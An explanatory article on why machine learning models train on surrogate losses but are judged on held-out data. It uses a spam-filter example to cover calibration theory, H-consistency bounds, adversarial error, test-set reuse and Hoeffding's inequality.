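# Why Machine Learning Models Are Trained on One Objective and Judged on Held-Out Data

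## What a model is trained on and what it is judged by

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a prediction rule from examples labeled with the right answer. To build a spam filter, for example, people mark thousands of emails as spam or legitimate, and a training procedure uses them to produce a rule for sorting unmarked mail. *Supervised Learning Foundations*, a chapter of an online AI textbook, gives other examples, such as a smart watch that uses heart rate and movement to predict whether its wearer is asleep or running.

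Training lowers a number that is easy to lower instead of the number people care about, and it uses old emails, although the filter has to sort new ones. To find out how well the filter works, developers score it on marked emails that they kept out of training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, summarizes the procedure as splitting the data, allowing anything on the training part, and ranking the models on the test part. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a new method now gains acceptance largely by beating the best earlier score on a benchmark, a public dataset with an agreed test.

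### The parts of a spam filter

An *example* is a pair (x, y). Here x describes an email and y is its label, 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate. *Loss and Gradient Descent*, a university lecture (Liu, 2024), uses four features: whether the message has hyperlinks, whether the sender is on the contact list, the proportion of misspelled words, and the length. A *model* f is a rule that turns x into a prediction. The lecture's linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a score. It predicts one class if the score is zero or more and the other if it is negative. Training means choosing the weights.

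The theory represents the source of the emails as a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y), called the *data distribution*. Nobody can write down D for a spam filter. *Empirical Risk Minimization*, a chapter of McGill University course notes, points out that it would cover every email that anyone might ever send.

A *loss* L(y, f(x)) is a number for how bad one prediction is. The simplest is zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The *risk* of a model is its average loss over the whole distribution:

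R(f) = E[L(y, f(x))], with (x, y) from D

The *empirical risk* is its average loss over a finite set S of n examples:

R̂(f, S) = (1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

If a filter missorts 12 emails out of 400, its empirical risk under zero-one loss is 0.03. Its risk is the share it would missort in all mail from D, which one can estimate but never observe. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik defined learning as minimizing the risk when the distribution is unknown and the training examples are the only information about it. Some risk is usually unavoidable, because people disagree about whether the same newsletter is spam. *Excess risk* is the difference between a model's risk and the lowest risk any model could reach. If the lowest possible risk is 1% and the filter's risk is 3%, its excess risk is 2 percentage points.

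Empirical risk is informative about risk only under an assumption about where the examples came from, usually that they are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed). This means that every example comes from the same distribution and no draw affects another. Under this assumption, a fixed model's average loss approaches its risk as the number of examples grows. Real email can violate both parts of the assumption. One spam campaign can deliver ten thousand near-copies of a message, which hold little more information than a single copy. Spammers also reword their messages once filters begin to catch them, so next year's mail follows a different distribution from this year's. A difference between the distribution of the training or test data and that of later cases is called a *distribution shift*.

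The *target measure* is the performance measure that matters for the task, and it need not be the error rate, which is the share of wrong answers. Suppose that blocking a legitimate email does ten units of harm and letting a spam message through does one. On 1,000 emails, filter A blocks 5 legitimate messages and lets 15 spam messages through, while filter B blocks 1 and lets 29 through. Filter A makes fewer errors (20 against 30), but it does more harm (65 units against 39). Someone has to choose the target measure for every application. Most of the research literature uses the error rate, and so do the examples from here on.

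### Two substitutions

*Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) says in its chapter on optimization that machine learning "usually acts indirectly". In pure optimization, lowering a cost J is the goal, as when a haulage firm looks for the shortest route. In learning, one lowers J in the hope of improving a different quantity, a performance measure P that the textbook defines with respect to the test set.

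Between J and P two things change at once, and it helps to keep them apart.

| | Training emails | New emails |
|---|---|---|
| Convenient loss | What training lowers (J) | Risk under the convenient loss |
| Target measure | Error rate on the training set | What people care about |

The loss changes down each column, and the data changes along each row. The convenient loss is a *surrogate loss*, which training minimizes in place of the target measure, usually because it is smooth or convex (bowl-shaped, so that every downhill path leads to the lowest value). Either change can cause problems even when the other is harmless.

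Log loss, a very common surrogate loss, is −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the right label and the logarithm is natural. Suppose two spam filters each classify the same three emails. The first gives the right label a probability of 0.51 each time, so it gets all three right, with an average log loss of 0.67. The second gives the right label probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.40, so it gets one wrong, but its average log loss is 0.31. Anyone who chooses by log loss will choose the filter that makes more errors, even if there are no other emails to classify.

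The difference between training data and new data can cause failure even without a surrogate objective. A spam filter could store every training email word for word, return the stored label when it meets one of them again, and pass everything else as legitimate. Its error rate on the training set would be zero, but it would let every new spam message through. Vapnik makes the general point that when there are few examples relative to the model's flexibility, zero training error does not guarantee a small probability of error. Usually the effect is milder, and the minimum of the empirical risk is slightly away from the minimum of the risk. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of another online textbook, shows this by plotting both curves for a toy problem.

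### Why training does not follow the error rate itself

Minimizing the error rate directly would avoid the first substitution, but most models train by *gradient descent*, which needs a loss with a slope. Gradient descent works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

The filter gives one spam message a score of −2. A score below zero means "legitimate", so the filter is wrong. Developers commonly turn scores into probabilities with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The message contains hyperlinks, so adding 0.1 to the hyperlink weight raises its score by 0.1.

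| Score | Probability of spam | Zero-one loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0.119 | 1 | 2.127 |
| −1.9 | 0.130 | 1 | 2.039 |
| −0.1 | 0.475 | 1 | 0.744 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0 | 0.644 |

Raising the score from −2.0 to −1.9 is an improvement, but zero-one loss stays at 1 until the score crosses zero, then drops all at once. Its slope is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, and Grosse concludes in *Training a Classifier* that gradient descent on it "will go nowhere". Averaging over 40,000 emails does not help, because the error rate is still flat between jumps. Log loss falls with every increase in the score. Its slope with respect to the score is the predicted probability minus the label, which at a score of −2.0 is 0.119 − 1 = −0.881, so gradient descent pushes the score up strongly.

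A loss function needs more than smoothness, as Grosse shows with squared error. If a model gives a spam message a score of −5, the logistic function converts that score to a spam probability of about 0.0067, which is a confident mistake. The slope of squared error with respect to the score is then only about −0.0066, so the worst mistakes hardly influence training. The slope of log loss at the same point is about −0.99, some 150 times as steep. Log loss also distinguishes bad predictions from terrible ones. It is 4.6 when the model gives the right label a probability of 0.01, and 11.5 when the probability is 0.00001. However, Grosse notes that the flatness of squared error can be an advantage when some training labels are wrong, because the model can learn to ignore those labels.

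Goodfellow and colleagues report that exactly minimizing the expected zero-one loss is typically intractable, even for a linear classifier, so a procedure that doesn't use slopes would still face this difficulty. They also give a reason to think that a surrogate can have advantages over zero-one loss. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, its zero-one loss on the training set can't improve, but training on log loss keeps pushing the two classes further apart, and test error often continues to fall for a long time. A model that estimates the probability of each label well can also pick the label with the least expected error. A surrogate is *calibrated* if minimizing its risk exactly, with no limit on the choice of model, also minimizes the classification error. This is a different property from having well-calibrated probabilities. Calibrated surrogates have theoretical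 guarantees that hold under certain conditions.

### Training, validation and test sets

Developers usually guard against the second substitution by dividing the marked emails before doing anything else. With 50,000 emails, a developer might use 40,000 to fit the weights (the *training set*), 5,000 to choose between fitted filters (the *validation set*), and 5,000 to judge the chosen filter (the *test set*). The validation and test sets are both *held-out* data, because neither is used to fit the weights.

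The validation set is used to decide when to stop training as well as which model to choose. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that training usually stops early, when performance on the validation set no longer improves, and that this performance is typically measured by the loss of real interest, such as zero-one loss. The surrogate loss may still have a steep slope at that point. The target measure can therefore be used to decide when to stop, even though it can't guide the training updates. Because the validation set is used to make these choices, the chosen model's validation score is biased upward. If twenty filters are compared on 5,000 emails, the best one owes part of its score to luck. The test set is kept out of these choices, so it gives a score without that bias.

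A test set gives a fair estimate of error on new data only while nobody uses it to choose between methods, and in practice people do. Vapnik's paper describes a postal database of handwritten and printed digits, with 9,709 training examples and 2,007 test examples, and lists the error rates of successive methods: 5.1%, 4.1%, 3.95% and 3.3%. The drop from 4.1% to 3.95% amounts to about three more test digits classified correctly. Nothing in the paper suggests that anyone tuned a method to those digits, but a research community that keeps whatever scores best on one test set is using it for validation.

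A simpler failure is *leakage*, in which training or model selection uses information that would not be available in real use. A spam filter's evaluation has this problem if copies of the test emails are in the training set, or if one of the filter's features records that the recipient later moved the message to the junk folder. When test items appear in a language model's training data, the leakage is usually called *contamination*.

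### Three reasons why a later score differs

Even a clean test score is the result on one particular sample. The McGill notes call it "just another proxy" for performance on the underlying distribution. What a user wants to know is how far the score will move when the filter meets later mail, and Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split that movement into three terms. Let the test set come from a distribution D and the later emails from a distribution D′. Then:

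later error − test error = (risk on D − test error) + (risk on D′ − risk on D) + (later error − risk on D′)

(Recht and colleagues subtract in the opposite order. Here, a positive term means that the later score is worse.) The equation holds for any model and any data because it only adds two quantities and subtracts them again. Assumptions enter only when someone argues that one of the terms is small.

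Recht and colleagues call the first term the *adaptivity gap*, which arises when people tune a model against a test set and so make its test error understate its risk. Training on the test set would be the extreme case. The *distribution gap* is the change in risk between D and D′, and it does not depend on chance. The last term is *sampling error*, which comes from chance in which later emails were sampled. Recht and colleagues call it the generalization gap, though other writers often use that name for the difference between training and test performance. The first term in the equation also includes the old test set's sampling error. That part belongs with sampling error, which leaves "adaptivity gap" for the part that repeated use produces.

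Suppose the spam filter's developer tries 200 versions on the same 5,000 test emails from the spring and keeps the best. In the autumn, someone labels 2,000 new emails and uses them to score the filter again.

| Quantity (all figures invented) | Error rate | Can anyone observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 test emails from spring | 2.0% | Yes |
| Risk on spring mail (D) | 2.6% | No |
| Risk on autumn mail (D′) | 4.1% | No |
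| 2,000 new emails from autumn | 4.4% | Yes |

The error rate has risen by 2.4 points. Of these, 0.6 arose before the filter was run on any new mail. Suppose 0.5 of that came from picking the best of 200 versions (the adaptivity gap) and 0.1 from test emails that happened to be easy. The change in the mail itself added 1.5 points (the distribution gap), and the autumn sample happened to be 0.3 points harder than autumn mail in general. The sampling error is the sum of the 0.1 and the 0.3, or 0.4 points. The terms can also be negative and cancel one another, so the score can stay the same even when these effects are present.

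The surrogate loss does not appear in this sum because both scores use the target measure. A poor surrogate can leave the filter with a higher risk than necessary, but the test score will accurately reflect that risk. Whether the score also holds for later mail is a separate question.

Each term calls for different evidence. Sampling error is easy to assess because its likely size follows from the number of examples. Recht and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 test images, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends at most one percentage point either way, so chance cannot explain a much larger drop. The other two terms are hard to tell apart. The developer of the spam filter cannot tell from 2.0% and 4.4% alone whether the difference comes from testing 200 versions or from the change to autumn emails. A second batch of spring emails, set aside unused from the start, would show which,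 because the emails would be of the same kind and only the tuning would differ. Recht and colleagues knew of no such batch for the two image benchmarks they studied, so they recreated the test sets and compared many models at once. They reasoned that if tuning were the cause, the newest models, which had been tuned the most, should have gained least on the new images.

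## What theory says about training on a surrogate loss

Most theory about surrogate losses concerns an idealized case with unlimited labeled training data from the same distribution as future data. If the developer of the spam filter had such data, the difference between old and new emails would no longer matter, but training would still lower a surrogate loss, while the developer wants few errors. The theory also takes the labels as given, so it can't help a developer whose labels record the wrong outcome.

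### Why the error rate is hard to minimize

Gradient descent can't minimize the error rate directly because the error rate is flat, but other search methods don't need a slope. A linear filter can split a finite set of emails in only finitely many ways, so a developer could in principle count the errors of every split and keep the best. But with four features and 40,000 emails there can be about 2 × 10¹⁷ splits, and a filter with one feature for each common word has far more.

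*Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (Ávila Pires and Szepesvári, 2016) cites several proofs that finding the classifier with the fewest training errors is NP-hard for some commonly used sets of models. A method that always solved this problem quickly could also be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody has such a method. The problem is hard in the usual case, where every available filter makes some errors. If some linear filter sorts all the training emails correctly, linear programming finds one quickly.

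### What hinge, logistic and exponential loss put in its place

From here on, the label y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The *margin* of an example is m = y × f(x), where f(x) is the filter's score. The margin is positive when the score has the right sign, and its absolute value is the score's distance from zero. Zero-one loss is 1 for a margin of zero or less and 0 otherwise. Three common surrogates replace this step function with a convex curve φ(m).

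| Margin | Zero-one | Hinge: max(0, 1 − m) | Logistic: ln(1 + e^(−m)) | Exponential: e^(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 2.13 | 7.39 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Logistic loss is the log loss from the earlier examples, written in terms of the margin. Support vector machines minimize hinge loss, logistic regression minimizes logistic loss, and AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers into one, minimizes exponential loss.

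The main theorem about such losses comes from Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*. They point out that if the score is linear in the weights, a convex φ makes the average loss convex in the weights too, so efficient methods can find its minimum. They also wrote that convex methods had largely displaced neural networks. Neural networks have since come back, and their scores are not linear in their weights, so their training loss isn't convex in the weights. The theorem still applies to them because it treats the loss as a function of the score, however the model produces that score.

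Even without the theorem, a low surrogate risk implies a low error rate, because hinge loss, exponential loss, and logistic loss divided by ln 2 are never below zero-one loss. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári show that this guarantee can be weak. Suppose all emails look alike to a spam filter, and the best it can do is misclassify 10% of them. The lowest possible hinge risk is then 0.2, so even the best filter is only guaranteed to misclassify at most 20%. A useful result has to compare excess risks, which subtract the lowest possible risk.

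### Calibrated surrogates

Take all emails with the same description x, and let η be the share of them that are spam. The filter must give them all one score s, and its average surrogate loss on them is

C(s) = η φ(s) + (1 − η) φ(−s)

If η = 0.7, the filter makes the fewest errors with a positive score. Under exponential loss, the expected loss is C(s) = 0.7e^(−s) + 0.3e^s, which is lowest at s = ½ ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.42, where it equals 0.917. The expected loss is 1 at a score of zero and higher at negative scores, so exponential loss penalizes every score on the wrong side.

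Bartlett and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let H(η) be the lowest value of C(s) over all scores, and H⁻(η) the lowest value over scores that are zero or have the wrong sign. A surrogate is *calibrated* if H⁻(η) is greater than H(η) for every η other than ½. A convex φ is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and its slope there is negative. Hinge, logistic and exponential loss all meet this condition.

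A downward slope alone does not guarantee that minimizing a surrogate loss will give the right classifications. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2m) for negative margins and e^(−m) for positive ones, which has a kink at zero. If 40% of the emails of some kind are spam, the score that minimizes the expected loss is exactly zero. Most of these emails are legitimate, but a score of zero favors neither class, so the tie-breaking rule decides how they are classified.

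### From excess surrogate risk to excess error

The theorem states that for every scoring rule f and every data distribution,

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate risk

Excess surrogate risk and excess error are both measured relative to the best that any rule could do. The function ψ, called the *psi-transform*, depends only on the surrogate. If the surrogate is calibrated, driving its excess risk to zero also drives the excess error to zero. If it isn't, this fails for at least one distribution.

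The proof compares how much one mistake raises the error rate with how much it raises the surrogate risk. If a filter puts emails with η = 0.7 on the wrong side, its error rate on them is 0.7 instead of 0.3, so the excess error is 0.4, or |2η − 1| in general. Under exponential loss, the same mistake raises the surrogate risk on those emails by at least H⁻(0.7) − H(0.7) = 1 − 0.917 = 0.083. Bartlett and colleagues define ψ as the largest convex function for which ψ(t) never exceeds this minimum increase when the excess error is t. Convexity lets them average over all kinds of email, because a convex function of an average is never more than the average of the function.

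For a convex calibrated loss, the cheapest score on the wrong side is zero, which costs φ(0). An excess error of t corresponds to η = (1 + t)/2, so

ψ(t) = φ(0) − H((1 + t)/2)

For exponential loss, putting the best score ½ ln(η/(1 − η)) into C(s) gives H(η) = 2√(η(1 − η)). With η = (1 + t)/2, this becomes √(1 − t²), so ψ(t) = 1 − √(1 − t²).

Hinge loss gives a different result. For scores between −1 and 1, C(s) = η(1 − s) + (1 − η)(1 + s) = 1 − (2η − 1)s, which is a straight line. If η is above ½, the minimum is at s = 1, where C(s) = 2(1 − η). With η = (1 + t)/2, this minimum is 1 − t, so ψ(t) = t.

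| Loss | ψ(t) | Excess error allowed by an excess surrogate risk of 0.02 | Allowed by 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | t | 2 points | 0.02 points |
| Squared hinge | t² | 14 points | 1.4 points |
| Logistic | ½[(1 + t) ln(1 + t) + (1 − t) ln(1 − t)] | 20 points | 2 points |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − t²) | 20 points | 2 points |

A developer who uses exponential loss has to reduce the excess surrogate risk to 0.0002 to get the guarantee that hinge loss gives at 0.02.

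These figures are worst cases, but Bartlett and colleagues prove that such cases exist. Suppose that 60% of emails are spam and that nothing in their descriptions distinguishes them from the rest. A filter that scores every email just below zero labels them all as not spam, so its error rate is 60%, when 40% is possible. Its exponential risk is about 1, and the lowest possible is 0.98. The filter's error rate is therefore 20 percentage points above the minimum, while its exponential risk is only 0.02 above. Under hinge loss, the gap in risk would be 0.2.

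Accuracy can fall this much only when some kinds of email are close to evenly split between spam and legitimate. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) derives a tighter bound for cases where every kind is at least some distance from an even split. If each kind is at least 80% spam or at least 80% legitimate, the bound for exponential loss becomes linear near zero, with excess error at most three times the excess surrogate risk. An excess surrogate risk of 0.02 then allows at most 6 percentage points of excess error instead of 20.

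Another loss may still train a better classifier than hinge loss. The theorem converts excess surrogate risk into excess error, but it doesn't determine how much excess surrogate risk remains after training on a given amount of data. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári note that this risk can shrink at different speeds for different losses. Bartlett and colleagues show that it can shrink especially fast for strictly convex losses such as the exponential.

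### When the model is limited

The theorem compares a filter with the best of all possible rules. Real filters come from a limited set, such as all linear filters, and the best rule may not be in it. In that case, minimizing a calibrated surrogate can produce one of the worst filters in the set.

Let the model be f(x) = wx, with a single weight w and no constant term. The data are three points at x = 1 with label +1 and one point at x = 10 with label −1. If w is positive, all four scores are positive, so the model gets three points right and its error rate is 25%. If w is negative, it gets only the point at x = 10 right, and its error rate is 75%.

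The average surrogate loss is [3φ(w) + φ(−10w)]/4. Its slope at w = 0 is

[3φ′(0) − 10φ′(0)]/4 = −7φ′(0)/4

A calibrated convex surrogate has a negative φ′(0), so this slope is positive. The average loss therefore falls as w moves below zero, and because it is convex, no positive w can have a lower loss than w = 0. Minimizing any such surrogate therefore gives a negative w, which misclassifies 75% of the points. The minimum is at w = −0.1 for hinge loss, with an average loss of 0.825, and at w ≈ −0.11 for exponential loss. More data from the same four-point distribution would not change the result.

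This happens because a convex loss keeps growing as a mistake gets larger. Changing w moves the score of the point at x = 10 ten times as much as the score of each other point, so that point outweighs the other three in the loss, though all four have equal weight in the error rate. A loss with a maximum value avoids this. The *ρ-margin loss* is 1 for negative margins, falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of ρ, and stays at 0 for larger margins. Its average on the four points is 0.25 for large positive w and 0.75 for large negative w, so it is lowest where the error rate is lowest. But the average loss now has two separate low regions, and gradient descent from a slightly negative w ends up in the higher one, at 0.75.

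The inequality from Bartlett and colleagues still holds in this example. An unrestricted rule could give x = 1 a positive score and x = 10 a negative one, with no errors and no hinge loss. Compared with that rule, the trained model has an excess error of 0.75, which is less than its excess hinge risk of 0.825. But the inequality doesn't guarantee that the trained model will be close to the best model of the form wx. Adding a constant would solve the problem here, because wx + b can separate the two groups.

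### H-consistency bounds

Zhong argues that guarantees about all possible rules are not relevant to learning with a restricted set of models, and develops *H-consistency bounds* in their place. H stands for the set of models under consideration. The bounds measure both the error and the surrogate risk against the best model in H:

(error − best error in H) + M₀₁ ≤ Γ[(surrogate risk − best surrogate risk in H) + M_φ]

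Γ is an increasing function that plays the role of the inverse of ψ. M₀₁ and M_φ are *minimizability gaps* for the zero-one loss and the surrogate, respectively. Each gap is the lowest risk that any single model in H can reach, minus the lowest average loss possible if the model could be chosen from H separately for each x. The gap is zero if H contains every rule, and large if the model that suits one kind of email is bad for another.

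The four-point example has large gaps.

| | Zero-one loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best single w | 0.25 | 0.825 |
| Best w chosen separately for x = 1 and x = 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimizability gap | 0.25 | 0.825 |

Training on hinge loss reaches the best hinge risk in H, so the surrogate term is zero. Γ is the identity for hinge loss here, so the bound becomes (error − 0.25) + 0.25 ≤ 0 + 0.825. It allows an error up to 57.5 percentage points above the best available, and the actual difference is 50 points. The bound is correct, but it doesn't make hinge loss a good surrogate here, because it accounts for the extra error in a separate term, the hinge loss gap of 0.825.

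In this example the new bound is no tighter than the old one, because wx can produce any score at either point. The new bound is an improvement when the scores are limited. Zhong's bounds for linear models depend on B, the largest constant that the model may add to its score. For hinge loss, ψ(t) = t becomes ψ(t) = min(B, 1) × t. If B is 0.5, an excess hinge risk of 0.02 allows an error up to 4 percentage points above that of the best model in the set, before accounting for the gaps.

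The weakness of the approach is that the gap depends on the unknown data distribution, and Zhong says that one "cannot hope to estimate or minimize" it. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that nobody has successfully analyzed the H-consistency of the deep networks in modern use. Some of the general theorems do cover any set of models that can produce every score at every input, including networks with an unrestricted constant in the output layer. But a developer who doesn't know the size of the gap can't use these theorems to determine how close a trained network is to the best one.

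### The square-root rate for smooth losses

H-consistency bounds also differ between hinge and exponential loss. Zhong proves that, under mild assumptions, the bound on excess error for smooth margin losses always grows like the square root of the excess surrogate risk when that risk is near zero. For logistic and exponential loss with no restriction on the model, the excess error is at most √2 times the square root of the excess surrogate risk.

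The reason is the curvature of the loss at zero. For emails with η = (1 + t)/2, the average loss C(s) has slope tφ′(0) and curvature φ″(0) at a score of zero. It can therefore fall by only about t²φ′(0)²/(2φ″(0)) before it turns upward, which is t²/2 for both logistic and exponential loss. If t is 0.02, putting these emails on the right side of zero lowers their error rate by 0.02 but their surrogate risk by only 0.0002. Hinge loss has no curvature at zero, so its average loss falls linearly, by t.

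However, hinge loss has a corner at a margin of 1, which slows optimization. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, give the standard rates. After T steps, the gap between the surrogate loss and its minimum shrinks like 1/T for smooth convex losses and like 1/√T for hinge loss. The bound on excess error scales with the square root of this gap for smooth losses and with the gap itself for hinge loss, so, ignoring constants, both guarantee an excess error of order 1/√T.

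Mohri and Zhong construct a loss with both advantages. It is convex and smooth, and excess error is at most the excess surrogate risk, plus the usual gaps. Their *linear-core surrogate* is a straight line with slope −1 for margins between −1 and 1, and it joins a smooth curve at each end without a corner. One version equals 2 − m in the middle, e^(1 − m) above 1, and 2 + e^(−1 − m) below −1. If the straight part extends only from −τ to τ, the guarantee weakens by a factor of 1/τ, and in their calculations a loss with τ = 0.00001 behaved just like logistic loss.

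In an image classification test with corrupted training labels, a multiclass version beat the multiclass form of log loss by 2.6%. This gain is small compared with the difference between the guarantees, as expected, because the guarantees describe the worst-case distribution. Researchers can learn how far loss and accuracy diverge in ordinary training only by measuring it.

### Unequal costs, several classes and rankings

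A surrogate loss is calibrated for a particular target measure. If blocking a legitimate email does ten units of harm and delivering spam does one, as assumed earlier, a filter should block a message only when the probability of spam is above 10/11, or about 91%. A filter that exactly minimizes hinge, logistic or exponential risk blocks every message above 50%. It would therefore block a message that is spam with probability 0.7, even though blocking does 3 units of expected harm and delivery does 0.7.

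With only two classes, the developer can fix this in two ways. One is to multiply the loss on every legitimate training email by ten, which moves the dividing line to 10/11 for all three losses. The other is to train as before and raise the score at which the filter starts to block. With logistic loss, the ideal score is ln(η/(1 − η)), so the new threshold is ln 10, or about 2.3. Raising the threshold doesn't work with hinge loss. Bartlett and colleagues show that the ideal score under hinge loss is +1 for every η above ½ and −1 for every η below ½, so messages with spam probabilities of 0.7 and 0.95 get the same score.

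With more than two classes, minimizing some popular surrogates can fail to minimize even the error rate. Crammer and Singer's multiclass hinge loss compares the score of the right class with the highest score among the other classes. Suppose 40% of people would file a certain email under "work", 30% under "personal" and 30% under "newsletters". If the three scores are tied, raising the score for "work" slightly lowers the loss for the 40% and raises it by the same amount for the other 60%. The average loss is lowest at the tie, so even exact minimization doesn't identify the most common class. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári report that this loss is calibrated only where some class has a probability of at least one half. They also derive a calibration function for the multiclass logistic loss, which doesn't have this problem.

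Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, study target measures that can be written as a table of costs, with a row for each true label and a column for each possible prediction. The table can include a column for "abstain", which suits a medical system that may pass a doubtful case to a doctor. They ask how many numbers a model has to learn for each input before a calibrated convex surrogate can exist. Search engines, for example, commonly learn one score for each of r documents and sort by score. Earlier work had shown that no convex surrogate makes this procedure calibrated for two standard measures of ranking quality, pairwise disagreement and mean average precision. Ramaswamy and Agarwal prove that any calibrated convex surrogate for these measures needs a number of scores that grows at least with the square of r.

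### Adversarial error

Spammers change their messages to get past filters, so a developer may want a filter that small changes can't fool. *Adversarial error* counts an example as wrong if any change to x of size at most γ makes the model misclassify it. The usual surrogate is a convex loss, such as hinge loss, evaluated at the worst such change. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) proves that such surrogates are not calibrated for adversarial error. The result applies to any set of models that includes the zero function and can classify each x robustly either way, including simple neural networks.

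To see why, suppose half the emails of some kind are spam. Because the loss is convex, moving the scores away from zero in either direction can't lower the average loss, so a score of zero everywhere minimizes it. But zero counts as wrong for both labels, so the adversarial error is 100%, while a filter that called all of these emails spam, even after the allowed changes, would have an error of 50%. A model whose scores aren't exactly zero can also fail on every one of these emails. If the allowed changes can push each score slightly above or below zero, the surrogate loss is almost the same and the adversarial error is still 100%.

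Zhong shows that for these surrogates, any H-consistency bound that holds for all distributions must allow at least 50 percentage points of excess error, even if the surrogate risk is the lowest in the hypothesis set. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that a poor choice of surrogate may help explain why networks score much lower on adversarial accuracy than on ordinary accuracy. Their theorems show that this is possible but don't measure how much of the difference it causes.

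The ρ-margin loss does better when evaluated at the worst allowed change. Zhong proves H-consistency bounds for it with linear models and with networks with one hidden layer. These bounds again contain a minimizability gap, which matters because no continuous loss of the margin is consistent for linear models under adversarial error without assumptions about the distribution. Awasthi and colleagues prove this, refuting a claim in a 2020 conference paper. Assumptions about the data can help convex losses too. Zhong obtains useful bounds for the worst-case version of hinge loss when every kind of email is far enough from an even split.

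### Disagreement discrepancy

The result of Marchant and colleagues concerns *disagreement discrepancy*, a target that researchers use to study distribution shift. Researchers take a fixed model trained on source data and train a second model, the *critic*, to agree with it on the source data and disagree with it on new, unlabeled data. The discrepancy is the rate of disagreement on the new data minus the rate on the source data. Researchers use its largest possible value to calculate an upper bound on the fixed model's error on the new data, so a critic that falls short of the maximum can make that bound too low.

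Disagreement is either zero or one on each example, so people train critics on surrogate losses. Marchant and colleagues prove that two existing surrogates are inconsistent when there are more than two classes, meaning that minimizing them can miss the largest discrepancy even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic. One surrogate uses log loss to reward agreement with the fixed model on the source data. On the new data, it rewards the critic for spreading probability evenly over the classes that the fixed model did not choose.

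Suppose there are ten classes, and an image is 0.8 times as common in the source data as in the new data. Disagreeing with the fixed model on this image gains 1 for every 0.8 it loses, so the critic should disagree. Under this surrogate, however, the best critic gives the fixed model's class a probability of 0.8/1.8, or 0.44, and each of the other nine classes 0.06. The fixed model's class is still the most probable, so the critic agrees with the fixed model.

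Marchant and colleagues propose a replacement, −log(1 − p), where p is the critic's probability for the fixed model's class. They state a theorem that this loss is consistent for any number of classes, but the same example suggests that the theorem needs a further condition. The best value of p is still 0.44, and the loss is the same however the critic divides the remaining 0.56 among the other classes. The critic disagrees with the fixed model if it gives all of the 0.56 to one class, but agrees if it spreads it evenly.

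In practice the replacement did better than the older losses. Across 130 combinations of models and shifts in image data, it found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of cases. Marchant and colleagues also used it to detect harmful shifts in heart disease records with five severity classes. With only ten new records per test, it reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.91, against 0.82 for the older loss. (This measure is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.)

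## What theory says a held-out score proves

A developer counts a trained filter's errors on a test set because theorems about surrogate losses can't predict how many errors that particular filter will make. Suppose the finished spam filter misclassifies 200 of 10,000 test emails. Its test error is 2%, but its risk could be higher or lower. Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result in probability theory, gives a bound on how far apart the two are likely to be.

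### From Hoeffding's inequality to a margin of error

Assume the developer fixed the filter before drawing the test emails, and the emails are i.i.d. Let Z be the zero-one loss on one test email. The n losses are then independent, and each has expected value R, the filter's risk. The test error R̂ is their mean.

The proof starts with the chance that R̂ exceeds R by at least ε. A quantity that is never negative can't often be far above its own average. Applied to e^(λn(R̂ − R)), for any positive number λ, this gives

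P(R̂ − R ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λnε) × E[e^(λn(R̂ − R))]

Because the losses are independent, the expectation on the right is a product of n identical factors, E[e^(λ(Z − R))]. Each factor is at most e^(λ²/8). To see this, take the factor's logarithm as a function of λ. At λ = 0 both its value and its slope are zero, and its curvature is always the variance of some quantity between 0 and 1, which can't exceed ¼. The whole bound is therefore e^(−λnε + nλ²/8). It is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same argument covers a test error that is too low, so

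P(|R̂ − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives a 95% margin of √(ln 40/(2n)). With 10,000 test emails, this is √(3.689/20,000) = 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. At 95% confidence, the filter's risk is therefore no more than about 3.4%. The 95% refers to the procedure of drawing a test set, which would give a test error further than this margin from the risk at most one time in twenty.

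| Test examples | 95% margin from Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2.7 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points |
| 40,000 | 0.7 points |
| 1,840,000 | 0.1 points |

Since n is under a square root, detecting a difference half as large takes four times the data.

Hoeffding's margin is conservative because it has to hold for every possible error rate. The usual normal approximation gives a margin of at most one percentage point for 10,000 examples, the figure Recht and colleagues used. When the error rate is near 2%, losses vary much less than in the worst case, so the approximation gives about 0.27 points.

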